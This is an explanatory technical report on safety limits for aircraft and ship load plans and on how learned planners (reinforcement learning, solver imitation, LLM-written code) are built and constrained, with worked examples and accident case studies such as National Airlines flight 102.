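# Assuring learned planners of safety-critical physical loads

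## Load plans, their limits and learned planners

A load plan assigns each item of cargo to a position on a ship, aircraft or other carrier, and for some carriers it also sets the loading order. A plan should use the space well, because empty space earns no revenue. To be safe, it must also keep the carrier within limits on its total weight, how that weight is spread over the structure, and the forces in the fastenings that hold the cargo still. Stowage planners at shipping lines and loadmasters at airlines have long drawn up these plans by hand, using charts and software. Programs now do a growing part of this work. Some of them are learned planners, meaning that training on data or in simulation, rather than a programmer, has set part of their behaviour.

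Bad loading can destroy aircraft and ships. Airbus describes a wide-body freighter whose load broke free just after take-off and slid aft. The nose pitched up, the crew could not recover, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. In another case, a single-aisle airliner struck its tail on the second leg of a trip because the load sheet covered only the first leg, and the remaining passengers all sat at the back, with their luggage in the aft hold. Of the accidents that Airbus traces to weight and balance, 35% involved a centre of gravity outside the certified limits and 21% an overweight aircraft. *Designing an Automatic Load Planning Tool for Military Transport Aircraft* (van Alkemade, 2026) cites a study by Van Es that found the risk of such accidents to be 8.5 times higher on cargo flights than on passenger flights.

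### What a planner decides

The centre of gravity of a loaded carrier is the point at which one can take its whole weight to act. To find it along the length of an aircraft, multiply each weight $w_i$ by its distance $x_i$ from a fixed reference point, add the products, and divide by the total weight:

$$x_{CG} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*Automatic air cargo selection and weight balancing* (Vancroonenburg, Verstichel and colleagues, 2013) gives a small example in which loads of 50, 50 and 100 at distances of 25, 45 and 75 balance at 55.

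Cargo reaches a freighter aircraft already packed in unit load devices, which are standard containers or netted pallets, and the load plan assigns each one a marked position on a deck. Positions can overlap, so one large unit may block four smaller places. The aircraft's centre of gravity must stay within the manufacturer's range, which changes with the aircraft's weight as fuel burns off. Each position and each section of floor also has a maximum weight, and some of these limits depend on the rest of the load. Vancroonenburg and colleagues give an example of a position that can hold 3 tonnes when the total payload is below 75 tonnes, and 4.5 tonnes when it is above. Planners typically finish the plan about half an hour before departure.

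The numbers are far larger for modern container ships, which can hold more than 20,000 twenty-foot units and often call at more than ten ports on a voyage. *AI2STOW* (van Twiller, Grbic and Jensen, 2025) describes the layout as a grid of bays along the ship, rows across it and tiers upwards, with steel hatch covers dividing each bay into a hold below and a deck area above. Several hours before arrival, the planner learns what the next port will load and must find a place for each container, given its weight, its destination and any special need, such as a power socket for refrigeration or distance from other dangerous goods. If a container for a later port is stacked above one for an earlier port, it has to be removed and reloaded, which takes crane time. This extra handling is a matter of cost, while stack weight, securing forces and stability affect safety.

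Stack weight is the combined weight of the containers in one vertical pile, and the strength of the structure beneath the pile limits it. Securing forces are the loads on the fittings that keep containers in place. Below deck, vertical steel guides hold the containers. On deck, twist locks join each container to the one under it, and lashing rods tie container corners to the deck or to a raised bridge. As the ship rolls and pitches, the cargo pulls on these fittings, and weight high in a stack pulls harder than the same weight at the bottom.

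Metacentric height, or GM, measures how strongly a ship resists small angles of heel. When a ship leans slightly, its underwater shape changes and the upward push of the water shifts towards the low side. The line of that push crosses the ship's centreline at a point called the metacentre, M. GM is the height of M above the ship's centre of gravity, G. While M is above G, the push turns the ship upright with leverage proportional to GM. Heavy containers on high tiers raise G and reduce GM. If G rises above M, the ship no longer returns upright by itself and may capsize.

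A stacked pallet is the smallest of the three cases and the first in time, because it must be built before it can go on the aircraft. *A Fast Optimization Approach For A Complex Real-Life 3D Multiple Bin Size* (2024) lists limits for it. Each box must lie inside the outline and overlap no other box. Enough of its base, or all four bottom corners, must rest on something. Nothing may stand on a box marked as non-stackable, and the finished pallet's centre of gravity must stay close to its geometric centre. The last limit also protects the aircraft's plan, since aircraft planners usually treat a unit's weight as if it acted at the middle of its position. Loading order matters more here than elsewhere. Lower boxes go on first, and in the "online" version of the problem the planner must place each box as it arrives, with little or no knowledge of what comes next.

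### Why good plans are hard to find

Five pallets and five positions allow 120 plans, and a computer can try them all. Forty units in forty positions allow about 8 × 10⁴⁷ plans if every unit fits everywhere. Load planning is also NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case of it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and few expect one to exist. The number of plans alone would not make load planning hard, because a list of forty names has just as many orders and a computer can sort it easily.

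Vancroonenburg and colleagues prove that aircraft loading is NP-hard using the simple case of an aircraft with a single open cargo area and one weight limit. Choosing the most profitable load for it is exactly the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem about filling a bag, so a program that solved all aircraft loading problems quickly would also solve the knapsack problem quickly. For ships, van Twiller and colleagues note that one part of load planning, avoiding containers on a hatch cover above cargo due off earlier, is NP-hard by itself.

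This result describes the worst case, and real cases can be much easier. It also concerns finding a plan, whereas recalculating the centre of gravity of a finished plan takes one multiplication per item.

### Solvers and hand-written rules

The established exact method is integer programming. Limbourg, Schyns and Laporte (2010), in *Automatic Aircraft Cargo Load Planning*, give a clear instance of it, built with the software company CHAMP Cargosystems. For every unit $i$ and position $j$ they define a variable $x_{ij}$ that equals 1 if the unit goes there and 0 if it does not. Each unit must take exactly one position, and each position at most one unit. With $a_j$ for the location of position $j$, $t$ for the target centre of gravity, $W$ for the total load and $\varepsilon$ for a small tolerance, the core of the model is:

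$$\min \sum_{i,j} w_i (a_j - t)^2 x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i,j} w_i (a_j - t)\,x_{ij} \le \varepsilon$$

The condition on the right keeps the load balanced. The quantity on the left pulls weight towards the middle. It is included because a plan can meet a short list of limits and still be dangerous. For example, a plan with heavy loads at the two ends and nothing between them could balance, but it would overstress the fuselage.

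A general-purpose program called a solver then searches for the best plan. It usually starts by letting the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy, and then fixes them to 0 or 1 step by step, discarding any set of choices that cannot lead to a better plan than the best found so far. If it runs to the end, it has proved that no better plan exists, and its plan meets every limit in the model to within rounding error. On real Boeing 747 loads, the solver took seconds and its plans were at least as good as those of an experienced loadmaster, who needs about 15 minutes for 40 units. Vancroonenburg and colleagues' model, which also chooses which cargo to leave behind, produced plans that were more profitable and better balanced than those of expert planners.

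So a single freighter with standard units hardly needs a learned planner for speed. The case for learning gets stronger as problems grow. van Alkemade tested an integer program on the C-130, a military transport. For fleets of up to six aircraft carrying only pallets, the program found feasible plans within ten minutes in 45.5% to 100% of cases. With troops and other cargo mixed in, a hybrid did better. It used tabu search to spread the items over the fleet, then an integer program to place them inside each aircraft. Tabu search is a hand-written method that repeatedly alters a plan without undoing recent changes.

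Hand-written rules like these, called heuristics, are faster but do not prove that a plan is optimal. Loadmasters follow one when they put the first units near the target centre of gravity and work outwards. A common heuristic for packing boxes is to list the corner points left by the boxes already placed and put the next box at the lowest one where it fits.

Ship planners usually split the task in two. A master plan assigns groups of containers to parts of the ship, and a slot plan then gives each container its cell. Integer programs exist for the first stage, including the one in *An Efficient Integer Programming Model for Solving the Master Planning Problem* (2024). *Literature Survey on the Container Stowage Planning Problem* (2023) rates the second stage as solved under researchers' current definition, but that definition leaves out lashing forces. The survey warns that miscalculating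 these forces can rule out a whole tier of containers. Researchers also assume that every master plan allows a feasible slot plan. Because these simplifications are so large, the survey finds it hard to tell how useful many published methods would be to industry.

### Four kinds of learned planner

Training can take over the whole choice of positions or only a small part of the search.

In reinforcement learning, the choice of placement is itself learned. A program places cargo in a simulation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that placements that led to high total reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a neural network that takes the present state of the load as input and outputs the next placement. People still write the simulator, the reward and any filter between the network and the finished plan, and anything they leave out of all three has no influence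 on training. No theorem guarantees that training ends at the best policy. Such proofs exist for simpler forms of reinforcement learning, but van Twiller and colleagues point out that neural networks do not meet the assumptions of those proofs. Most academic work on learned ship stowage uses reinforcement learning, including *AI2STOW*, *Navigating Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping* (van Twiller, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2025) and *A Benchmark Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for the Container Stowage* (Huang, Chennakeshava and colleagues, 2025), which compares five algorithms. For pallets, *SAR* (2026) uses learning both to choose among waiting boxes and to rank places for the chosen box, while *Online 3D Bin Packing with Fast Stability Validation and Stable Rearrangement Planning* (2025) combines learned stacking with a fast conventional stability test.

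A second approach trains a network to imitate a solver. Engineers run the solver offline on many past or invented cases, and the network learns to predict its answers, which takes far less time than solving each new case. *Optimization-based Learning for Dynamic Load Planning in Trucking Service Networks* (2023) does this for parcel trucks. The network predicts how many trailers to send out from each terminal, and a conventional repair step then adjusts the numbers to satisfy the constraints and divides the parcels among routes. The network needs consistent answers to learn from, but many load plans are equally good, and a solver may return quite different ones for nearly identical inputs. The paper therefore reformulates the problem so that the solver always returns whichever of the best plans is closest to a fixed reference plan.

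A network can also guide a solver, which then produces the plan. *Streamlined Constraint Reasoning via CNN Pattern Recognition on Enumerated Solutions* (2026) includes a simplified vessel problem in which rectangles must fit on a deck with minimum distances between incompatible classes of cargo. The network trains on pictures of valid layouts and near misses, and the patterns that distinguish them become extra constraints that narrow the solver's search. One such constraint requires any container that would fit the deck's width in either orientation to leave room for its longer side. If a pattern is wrong, the solver may miss good plans or find none, but any plan it finds will still satisfy every original constraint in the model. The first two kinds lack this guarantee without an added safeguard.

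The newest kind is planning code that a language model writes. The model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them on test cases, and the better ones seed the next round. The language model is trained, but the resulting planner is ordinary code that engineers can read, test and freeze, and the language model need not run when the planner does. Which programs the search keeps depends on what the evaluator measures. In the container-loading task of *Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* (2026), a program's score is the share of the volume it fills, or zero if a box sticks out, overlaps another or stands the wrong way up. *DGA2D* (2026) also scores container loading by fill rate. Neither score includes weight, so a program would not be penalised for putting every heavy box at one end.

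### Prototypes and products

Most of the planners described so far are research prototypes. *AI2STOW*, a typical case, was tested on simulated voyages of a ship of realistic size. The best-known aviation example is also a prototype. In *Intelligent C-17 Load Planning for Flight Optimization*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, McAlister, Jones and McConville (2026) studied historical flights of the US Air Force's C-17. The aircraft can lift 170,900 pounds, but many of the flights carried only a few pallets. They built conventional optimisers and predictive models to schedule three weeks of flights at a time. The learned model predicted the optimal number of flights with 97.9% accuracy and the optimal flight for a given piece of cargo with 89.3%. The report puts the gain at 23% fewer flights and 15% better use of cargo capacity.

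These large savings come from deciding which flight each item takes. Each item's position on board, which affects the centre of gravity, is decided separately. Putting an item on the wrong flight wastes capacity, but it endangers an aircraft only if whoever later positions the cargo gets the balance wrong. Fuller aircraft leave that person less room to adjust the load.

The US military already plans aircraft and ship loads with a system called ICODES. According to Tapestry Solutions, the Boeing subsidiary that develops it, built-in modules for stowage, hazardous cargo, trim and stability flag violations and show warnings as the user works. Boeing (2025) announced nine experimental AI functions for ICODES, eight of which the government chose for full development, with production targeted for June 2026. The prototypes Boeing names help users enter and validate cargo data, query records and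 get answers about the software, but none assigns cargo to positions. In April 2026, Air University's *Optimization of Cargo Planning with ICODES* (2026) still presented how to improve load planners' tools as a research question.

The clearest case of a learned planner among products in daily use is at a port. China Daily's *AI stowage system launched at Ningbo-Zhoushan Port* (2025) reports that engineers trained a large model on 20 years of the port's operating data and worked with veteran planners to incorporate their expertise. The system plans 3,000 containers in 20 minutes, a task that took people over three hours, and saves more than 30 container moves per plan. Every published gain is in time, moves or money. For a Lithuanian terminal, Port Technology International's *RBS deploys AI vessel planning at Klaipėdos Smeltė* gives the vendor's figure of 20 seconds for 3,000 containers and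 the terminal's figure of two minutes. People then spend some minutes validating the plan.

Elsewhere, the label "AI" is weak evidence that a planner uses learning. CHAMP Cargosystems advertises an "AI-powered autoload" in *Cargospot Weight & Balance* that plans a complex load in five seconds, in software used to load more than 100 freighters a day. Air Freight News describes its adoption by CMA CGM Air Cargo, and CHAMP Cargosystems (2026) announced its use on the first converted Boeing 777-300ERSF freighters in live operation. But Livingston (2017), in *Silk Way West takes CHAMP load-planning software live*, had already reported an auto-load feature in use on 747s, and CHAMP was the industrial partner for the 2010 integer program. The company does not state which part of autoload, if any, comes from training, and it may well be a solver under a newer name.

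Version 2 of the Steel Load Planner, which the ship certification society DNV launched in June 2026, raises the same doubt. More than 100 vessels had used the application by then. The new version produces what DNV calls "AI optimized" plans for heavy steel coils, with a structural assessment, in under five minutes, and passes the centres of gravity to the ship's loading computer. Anyone assuring such a tool should first ask the supplier which outputs depend on trained parameters.

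### A worked example

The later arguments use the example of a small aircraft with invented figures. Without cargo, it has a mass of 60,000 kg and its centre of gravity is 20.0 m behind the reference point. It has five cargo positions, at 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 m behind that point, and each can hold up to 6,000 kg. The pallets weigh 5,500, 5,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,500 kg. The loaded mass may not exceed 82,000 kg, and the centre of gravity must lie between 19.6 and 20.4 m. All five pallets bring the aircraft to 80,000 kg, which is within the mass limit however they are arranged.

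| Position | Aft plan | Central plan |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 2,500 kg | 4,000 kg |
| 16 m | 3,000 kg | 5,500 kg |
| 20 m | 4,000 kg | 2,500 kg |
| 24 m | 5,000 kg | 5,000 kg |
| 28 m | 5,500 kg | 3,000 kg |
| Sum of mass × position, cargo | 432,000 kg·m | 390,000 kg·m |
| Centre of gravity | 20.4 m | 19.875 m |

The empty aircraft contributes 60,000 × 20.0 = 1,200,000 kg·m. The aft plan puts the center of gravity at (1,200,000 + 432,000) / 80,000 = 20.4 m, exactly on the rear limit. The central plan puts it at (1,200,000 + 390,000) / 80,000 = 19.875 m, which is 0.275 m from the nearer limit. Both plans are feasible, as are the other 118.

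They differ in fuel use. As Airbus explains, an aircraft's weight acts ahead of the point where its lift acts, which tips the nose down, so the tail has to push downwards to keep the aircraft level. The wings must support that push as well as the weight, which adds drag. Moving the centre of gravity aft brings it closer to the point of lift, so the tail doesn't have to push as hard. Limbourg and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that a shift of less than 75 cm on a long-range aircraft saves 4,000 kg of fuel over 10,000 km. If the centre of gravity is too far aft, however, the aircraft becomes unstable and has trouble recovering from a stall.

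Suppose a planner's reward rises as the predicted fuel burn falls. Training then favours the aft plan, which orders the pallets from lightest at the front to heaviest at the back and has the rearmost centre of gravity of the 120 possible orders. Swapping the last two pallets would move the centre of gravity forward by 2.5 cm and burn slightly more fuel, but a reward without a term for margin would not count the added margin. On a real A320, according to Airbus, a 150 kg trolley rolling from the back of the cabin to the front shifts the centre of gravity by more than 5 cm. The aft plan has no room for a shift of that size towards the tail, or for a rear pallet slightly heavier than its label.

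An integer program with the same objective would also choose the aft plan, so the objective, not learning, pushes the plan to the limit. The solver, however, computes the plan's value of 20.4 and compares it with the limit of 20.4 in its model. A policy network has only learned from past rewards roughly where the penalties begin, and with a different set of pallets it may stop just short of the limit or just beyond it.

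## Writing the safety limits down

The two plans in the worked example are feasible under three limits: weight per position, total mass and centre of gravity. A real ship or aircraft has dozens of limits, scattered across regulations, manuals and certificates, and someone has to collect them into a list before anyone can train a planner or check its plans. Filters, plan checkers and mathematical proofs all rely on that list, so none of them can detect a breach of a limit that is missing from it.

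Each entry needs a formula that a program can evaluate, a unit, a source, and the times when the limit applies. A rule such as "cargo must not shift" should therefore be replaced with one that a program can calculate, such as "the straps that stop this vehicle sliding aft can together hold 1.5 times its weight." The source should include the edition, because rules change. Deutsche Flagge's *2008 IS Code / Amendment Status*, a page for ships under the German flag, lists amendments to the international stability code in 2011, 2015 and 2016, the last of which took effect only in 2020.

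### Stability of an undamaged ship

GM describes a ship's stability only at small angles of heel. For larger angles, naval architects use the righting lever, GZ, which is the horizontal distance between the downward line of the ship's weight and the upward line of the water's push. A graph of GZ against the angle of heel shows how strongly the ship resists heeling at each angle. The area under the graph up to a given angle measures the energy that wind or waves must supply to heel the ship that far.

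The UN's shipping agency, the IMO, set the main limits in *Adoption of the International Code on Intact Stability, 2008* (2008), which gives minimum values for GM and for this curve. "Intact" means the hull is undamaged. The general criteria are mandatory for cargo and passenger ships at least 24 m long. For container ships over 100 m, a government may instead apply criteria whose limits are fixed numbers divided by a factor C, which depends on the hull and the load.

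| Quantity | General criteria | Container ships over 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| GM | at least 0.15 m | none |
| Area under GZ curve, 0° to 30° | at least 0.055 m·rad | at least 0.009/C m·rad |
| Area, 0° to 40°* | at least 0.09 m·rad | at least 0.016/C m·rad |
| Area, 30° to 40°* | at least 0.03 m·rad | at least 0.006/C m·rad |
| GZ at some angle of 30° or more | at least 0.2 m | at least 0.033/C m |
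| Peak of the GZ curve | at 25° or more | at least 0.042/C m high |
| Area up to the flooding angle | none | at least 0.029/C m·rad |

*Or to the angle at which water enters through openings, if that is smaller.

C contains the square root of the ratio of the ship's draught to KG, the height of the centre of gravity above the keel. Stowing heavy containers high raises KG, which both reduces GZ and raises the minimum.

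The Code adds a wind test. A steady side wind may heel the ship by no more than 16°, or 80% of the angle at which the deck edge goes under, if that is smaller. The ship then rolls towards the wind, and a gust half as strong again pushes it back. It passes if its righting lever can absorb the energy of that swing before the ship reaches a dangerous angle. The steady wind's heeling lever, in metres, is

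$$l = \frac{P A Z}{1000\, g\, \Delta}$$

where P is a pressure of 504 pascals, A the side area above the waterline, Z the height of that area's centre above the centre of the underwater side area, g the acceleration due to gravity, and Δ the ship's displacement in tonnes. A includes the deck cargo, so a tall stack of empty containers makes the test harder to pass although it weighs little.

Most of these criteria reduce to a single number. For a given displacement and trim (the difference in draught between bow and stern), the hull's shape fixes a lever KN at each angle φ, and GZ = KN − KG sin φ. The first area limit then becomes a ceiling on KG:

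$$KG \le \frac{\int_0^{30^\circ} KN\, d\varphi - 0.055}{1-\cos 30^\circ}$$

The other criteria also each give a maximum KG, and the lowest one applies. A ship's stability booklet can therefore show maximum KG as a single curve against draught. The curve has to cover every trim at which the ship operates, unless the government agrees that trim makes little difference.

A ship that meets all these criteria can still roll violently at sea, because waves change the righting lever as they pass along the hull, and in some conditions this makes the rolling build up. IMO names this phenomenon in the Code but sets no numerical limit for it. The list should still record it as a hazard that needs simulation or advice to the crew on course and speed.

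### The rest of the ship's list

| Limit | Test | Source | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull strength | Shear force (kN) and bending moment (kN·m) within the permitted value at each point along the hull | Loading manual | In port and at sea, with separate values |
| Damage stability | KG (m) below the approved curve, or survival of every listed damage case | Approved stability documents | Whole voyage |
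| Visibility | Hidden water ahead of the bow no longer than two ship lengths or 500 m, whichever is less | SOLAS, the main ship safety treaty | Whole voyage |
| Dangerous goods | Required separation (m, bays or holds) between every incompatible pair | International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code | While both are aboard |
| Stack weight | Sum of container weights (t) within the stack's maximum | Ship's manuals | After every lift |
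| Securing forces | Force (kN) in each rod, twist lock and container within its rating | Cargo Securing Manual | At sea |

A hull bends because weight and buoyancy do not match at every point along it. Adding up the difference from one end gives the shear force, and adding up the shear force gives the bending moment.

A ship has damage stability if it would stay afloat and upright with certain compartments flooded. According to Overheid.nl's *Definitions and interpretations* (2013), a Dutch government text on stability instruments, software may compare a load with a limit curve or with previously approved loads, or work through a set of damage cases. For tankers, approval of one loading condition does not extend to variants of it, because the approved one may have zero margin. Resemblance to an approved load is therefore no reason to accept a learned planner's output.

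The visibility limit follows from simple geometry. If the eye of the person steering is $h_e$ above the water, and a stack at distance $x$ ahead rises to $h_s$, the line of sight over the stack meets the water at $x h_e/(h_e - h_s)$ from the eye. For a known draught and trim, this gives a maximum height for each stack. The limits on dangerous goods are harder to reduce to a simple number because they apply to pairs of containers, and 100 containers of dangerous goods make 4,950 pairs.

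A larger GM helps a ship meet the stability limits but puts more strain on the lashings. By the Code's approximate formula, a given ship's roll period is proportional to 1/√GM, so quadrupling GM halves the period and, for the same angle of roll, quadruples the peak angular acceleration. A planner rewarded for a large GM would load the ship in a way that increases this strain.

These forces are also the clearest case of a non-linear limit. DNV's *Rethinking stowage* notes that lashing rods can pull but not push, so which rods carry load depends on how the stack moves. Twist locks also have some play, which lets containers shift before the locks engage. The method in DNV's *New container lashing rules* therefore recalculates a three-dimensional model of the stack until the forces stop changing. A linear calculation can be too strict or too lenient. DNV finds that the full calculation often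 allows more cargo than the traditional method, especially with lashings on the outside of the stack. But Riviera's *Cargo stowage rules react to container ship challenges*, reporting on work at the classification society ABS, describes a study of ships carrying 3,000 to 4,000 twenty-foot units. In that study, gaps in the twist locks produced much higher rod loads than linear analysis predicted.

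### Limits that change along the way

A load that is safe at departure may become unsafe later. In an invented example, a ship leaves port at 50,000 tonnes with KG at 13.0 m and its metacentre 13.9 m above the keel, so GM is 0.9 m. It then burns 2,000 tonnes of fuel from tanks centred 2 m above the keel, which raises KG to (650,000 − 4,000)/48,000 = 13.46 m. If the metacentre stays where it was, GM falls to 0.44 m.

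The tanks are now part-empty as well. Liquid in a part-filled tank runs to the low side when the ship leans, which weakens stability just as a higher centre of gravity would. If this "free surface" effect reduces GM by 0.30 m, the corrected GM is 0.14 m, below the minimum of 0.15 m.

For this reason IMO requires calculations both for departure with full fuel and stores and for arrival with 10% of each left. The correction applies to any tank less than 98% full. If the crew will fill or empty ballast tanks at sea, the calculation must use the worst moment of that operation. Ice on deck adds weight high up, so it belongs on the list for cold routes.

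Each state during loading needs a test too. Suppose the main wheels of the aircraft in the worked example stand 20.8 m behind the reference point, so that it tips onto its tail if its centre of gravity moves behind them. If loaders follow the aft plan but start at the tail, the first two pallets put the centre of gravity at 1,474,000/70,500 = 20.9 m, and the aircraft tips. If they start at the front, the centre of gravity never moves behind 20.4 m. So a plan must specify the loading order to pass this test.

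The flight then burns 10,000 kg of fuel from tanks centred at 19 m. Under the aft plan, the centre of gravity moves to (1,632,000 − 190,000)/70,000 = 20.6 m, which is behind the rear limit if that limit has not moved. Under the central plan, it ends at 20.0 m, well inside that limit.

### An aircraft's list

An aircraft has maximum masses, in kilograms, for taxi, take-off, landing and the loaded aircraft without fuel. It also has limits on its centre of gravity, cargo positions and floor sections. Manuals give the centre-of-gravity range in metres or as a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width. Restraint limits compare the strength of the locks or straps, in newtons or pounds of force, with the load the cargo exerts in each direction. These limits come from the manufacturer's weight and balance manual and any approved supplement for equipment that another company installed.

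The forward and aft limits on the centre of gravity prevent different problems. As Airbus explains, if the centre of gravity is too far forward, the tail surfaces reach full deflection before they can raise the nose. If it is too far aft, the pilots may be unable to hold the nose down when they apply full power to abandon a landing. The nose wheel may also grip the runway too lightly to steer.

The usable range is only 1.34 m on an A320 that is 37.57 m long. It is narrower than the range in which the aircraft can fly safely because Airbus subtracts margins for differences in passenger weight and fuel density, movement in the cabin, moving flaps, and rounding. The list should record what each margin covers so that a designer does not rely on it for another error as well.

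### The shorter lists in research

Research planners usually work with far fewer limits. In their planner for uncertain demand, van Twiller and colleagues limit cargo by demand and by container capacity, and they bound the ship's longitudinal and vertical centre of gravity. All of these are linear. The rear bound on the centre of gravity, for instance, becomes

$$\sum_i w_i (x_i - x_{max}) \le 0$$

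where each container adds a fixed amount for its position, whatever the others do. Stack weight is linear as well, and so is the KG ceiling while displacement and trim stay fixed. When they vary, the ceiling becomes a curve. The wind test, damage cases and lashing forces need longer calculations, some of them iterative.

van Twiller and colleagues acknowledge that their test cases do not fully capture non-convex constraints, meaning limits under which a blend of two feasible plans can be infeasible. Other models are cruder. *Modified Integer Model for Solving the Master Bay Problem* describes earlier work that treats the ship as a single bay and every container as a twenty-foot unit, and so ignores the rule against standing twenty-foot containers on forty-foot ones. There are exceptions: *A Representative Formulation of the Container Vessel Stowage Problem* (2022) has both hydrostatic limits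 and lashing forces among its subjects.

A short list of limits is tolerable in a first-stage planner if a later step checks the rest early enough to change the plan. In an investigation involving the container ship YM Efficiency, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2020) found that Yang Ming's planners ashore did not make sure their plans met the ship's lashing-force limits. Only the crew's checks on board could stop an unsafe plan, and they came so late that changes were commercially awkward. Yang Ming has since required the lashing check ashore as well, and on some classes of ship it introduced the same approved software ashore and on board.

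### National Airlines flight 102

A listed limit can also be wrong. On 29 April 2013, a National Airlines Boeing 747-400 freighter crashed about 30 seconds after takeoff from Bagram in Afghanistan, killing all seven people aboard. It is probably the unnamed freighter in Airbus's account of loose cargo. The US National Transportation Safety Board set out the causes in *Steep Climb and Uncontrolled Descent During Takeoff* (2015).

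The aircraft carried five armoured military vehicles: two 12-ton M-ATVs and three 18-ton Cougars. The airline had never carried five at once, or any Cougar. The vehicles were too big for the standard units that lock into the deck, so loaders put them on pallets along the centreline and strapped them to the floor. The crew calculated a weight of 675,296 pounds, below the maximum of 870,000, and a centre of gravity at 30.4%, within the permitted range of 15.5% to 33%. They had left out the pallets and straps, but including these moved the centre of gravity only to 31.7%.

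The crew had already had a warning on the leg from Camp Bastion. The vehicles moved a couple of inches, one strap broke and others came loose, although the flight recorder showed no unusual forces. The captain called it "scary". The crew understood that the loadmaster was tightening the straps, and they took off again.

As the nose came up, the rear M-ATV slid backwards through the bulkhead at the end of the cabin. It damaged two of the four hydraulic systems and the mechanism that sets the angle of the horizontal tail. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and fell. In Boeing's simulations, the aircraft stayed controllable even with all five vehicles at the back and the centre of gravity at 56%, as long as the hydraulics and tail worked. The shift in balance alone therefore did not cause the crash, so a restraint limit has to protect the structure behind the cargo as well as keep the centre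 of gravity within bounds.

The airline's chief loadmaster had written the strap rule. For an M-ATV weighing 27,566 pounds, the straps had to resist 1.5 times its weight towards the tail, or 41,349 pounds. Each strap was rated for 5,000 pounds but counted as 3,750 for safety, so the rule required 12 straps. Another 12 kept the vehicle from moving forward. The chief loadmaster later redid the calculation with higher vehicle weights and larger sideways and upward loads, and got 32 straps per M-ATV and up to 46 per Cougar. The loadmaster on the accident flight had used 24 per M-ATV and 26 per Cougar, so the NTSB found that the load did not comply even with the airline's own procedure.

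Following the procedure would not have made the load safe. The procedure assumed that every strap ran at 30° and could hold 3,750 pounds lengthwise, sideways and upwards at the same time. That figure included a safety margin for the strap, but the fittings that held the straps to the floor's seat tracks were weaker. Under Boeing's manual, each fitting could hold at most 2,769 pounds, depending on the strap's angle, and could be counted in only one direction. Twelve fittings could resist at most 33,228 pounds, about a fifth less than the load required.

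The airline's manual also left out required restraint information from the manufacturers. The manufacturers' manuals had a rule for rigid cargo taller than 96 inches, which could crush the people on the upper deck in an emergency landing. Such cargo needed restraint against nine times its weight, or enough crushable cargo in front to stop it. When the handling company asked about precautions, the chief loadmaster's reply covered only ballast and balance.

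After the crash, Boeing calculated that the aircraft could have carried one M-ATV, with 60 straps and crushable cargo ahead of it, but no Cougars, because the floor was too weak where they would have had to stand. Telair, which made the deck's cargo system, concluded that the aircraft could have carried none of the vehicles. Telair's manual still required the crushable cargo to sit "directly forward" of the vehicle, a phrase that Boeing had since dropped from its own manual. Telair took the phrase to mean with no gap, and cargo placed that way blocked access to tie-down points. The two manufacturers reached different answers from wording their manuals had once shared, so an entry in the list should state how such wording is to be read.

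The government inspector responsible for the airline had thought that "if they were following their manual, there should not be an issue." A planner that followed the airline's strap rule perfectly would have deserved no more confidence. The load of five vehicles would still be a good test of a corrected list of limits, which should reject it.

### Hazards and safeguards

If a planner and its checker use the same list, one wrong entry makes both fail (a common-cause failure). The first two hazards below therefore need safeguards outside the software.

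| Hazard | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A limit is missing from the list | Yang Ming's planning ashore without lashing forces | Review against every manual and certificate by someone who did not write the list |
| The list states a limit wrongly | National Airlines' strap rule | Numbers from approved manufacturers' data, tried on loads with known answers |
| The plan breaks a limit | A centre of gravity just behind 20.4 m | An independent plan checker |
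| The input data are wrong | The 2020 TUI loadsheets that counted adults as children, or the ballast figures on the car carrier Golden Ray | Weighing and plausibility checks |
| Loaders depart from the plan | Two containers in each other's places | Position checks, and measurement of the loaded carrier where possible |
| No acceptable plan arrives in time | The checker rejects every plan shortly before departure | A tested fallback, including the option to stop loading |

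## Building the limits into the planner

Training a network only for revenue or fuel savings does not keep its plans within the limits. Designers therefore add penalties during training, masks that remove forbidden choices, projection that moves a proposal to a nearby feasible one, or a repair step that edits the finished plan. Most planners combine several of these methods, and each method acts only on the limits that the designers specified for it.

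### Penalties

A penalty worsens the training score whenever a proposal breaks a limit. For linear limits, write the proposal as a list of amounts x, one per location. Each row of a matrix A holds the coefficients of one limit and b holds the bounds, so the limits together read Ax ≤ b. The excess over each limit is (Ax − b)₊, where the plus sign turns negative entries into zero. Training then minimises

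$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{planner}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda^\top (Ax-b)_+\right]$$

The first term falls as the planner earns more, 𝔼 is the average over training cases, and λ is the penalty for each unit of excess.

Penalties make violations smaller on average but guarantee nothing about any single plan. The planner can score better by breaking a limit if the penalty is too low, and it leaves usable space empty if the penalty is too high. Van Twiller and colleagues add that the right balance shifts as the ship fills, which makes fixed penalties hard to tune. Primal–dual training adjusts the penalties automatically, raising them while violations persist, but it still controls violations only on average. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pinet* that some linear problems have no solution once penalties replace the limits. If each extra container adds more to the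 score than its violation subtracts, the planner can always improve the score by adding another.

In the *AI2STOW* tests, a planner that relied on penalties alone produced no feasible plan on voyages of four, five or six ports. Penalties can still help in training by bringing proposals closer to meeting the limits, which leaves less for a later step to correct.

### Masks

A mask suits a planner that picks from a list, such as the free positions on a deck. The network gives every option a score. The mask then tests each option against the limits and sets the score of every forbidden one to minus infinity, so its probability is zero when the program turns the scores into probabilities. If the test is exact and runs at every step, no step can break the limits it covers.

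Even with the mask, the planner may reach a dead end. Suppose the tail position of the five-pallet aircraft could hold only 3,000 kg. A mask would keep the three heavy pallets out of it, but the planner could put the two light ones elsewhere first, leaving none light enough for the tail. Avoiding this requires checking before each placement that the remaining pallets can still be placed within the limits, or using a planner that can undo a choice.

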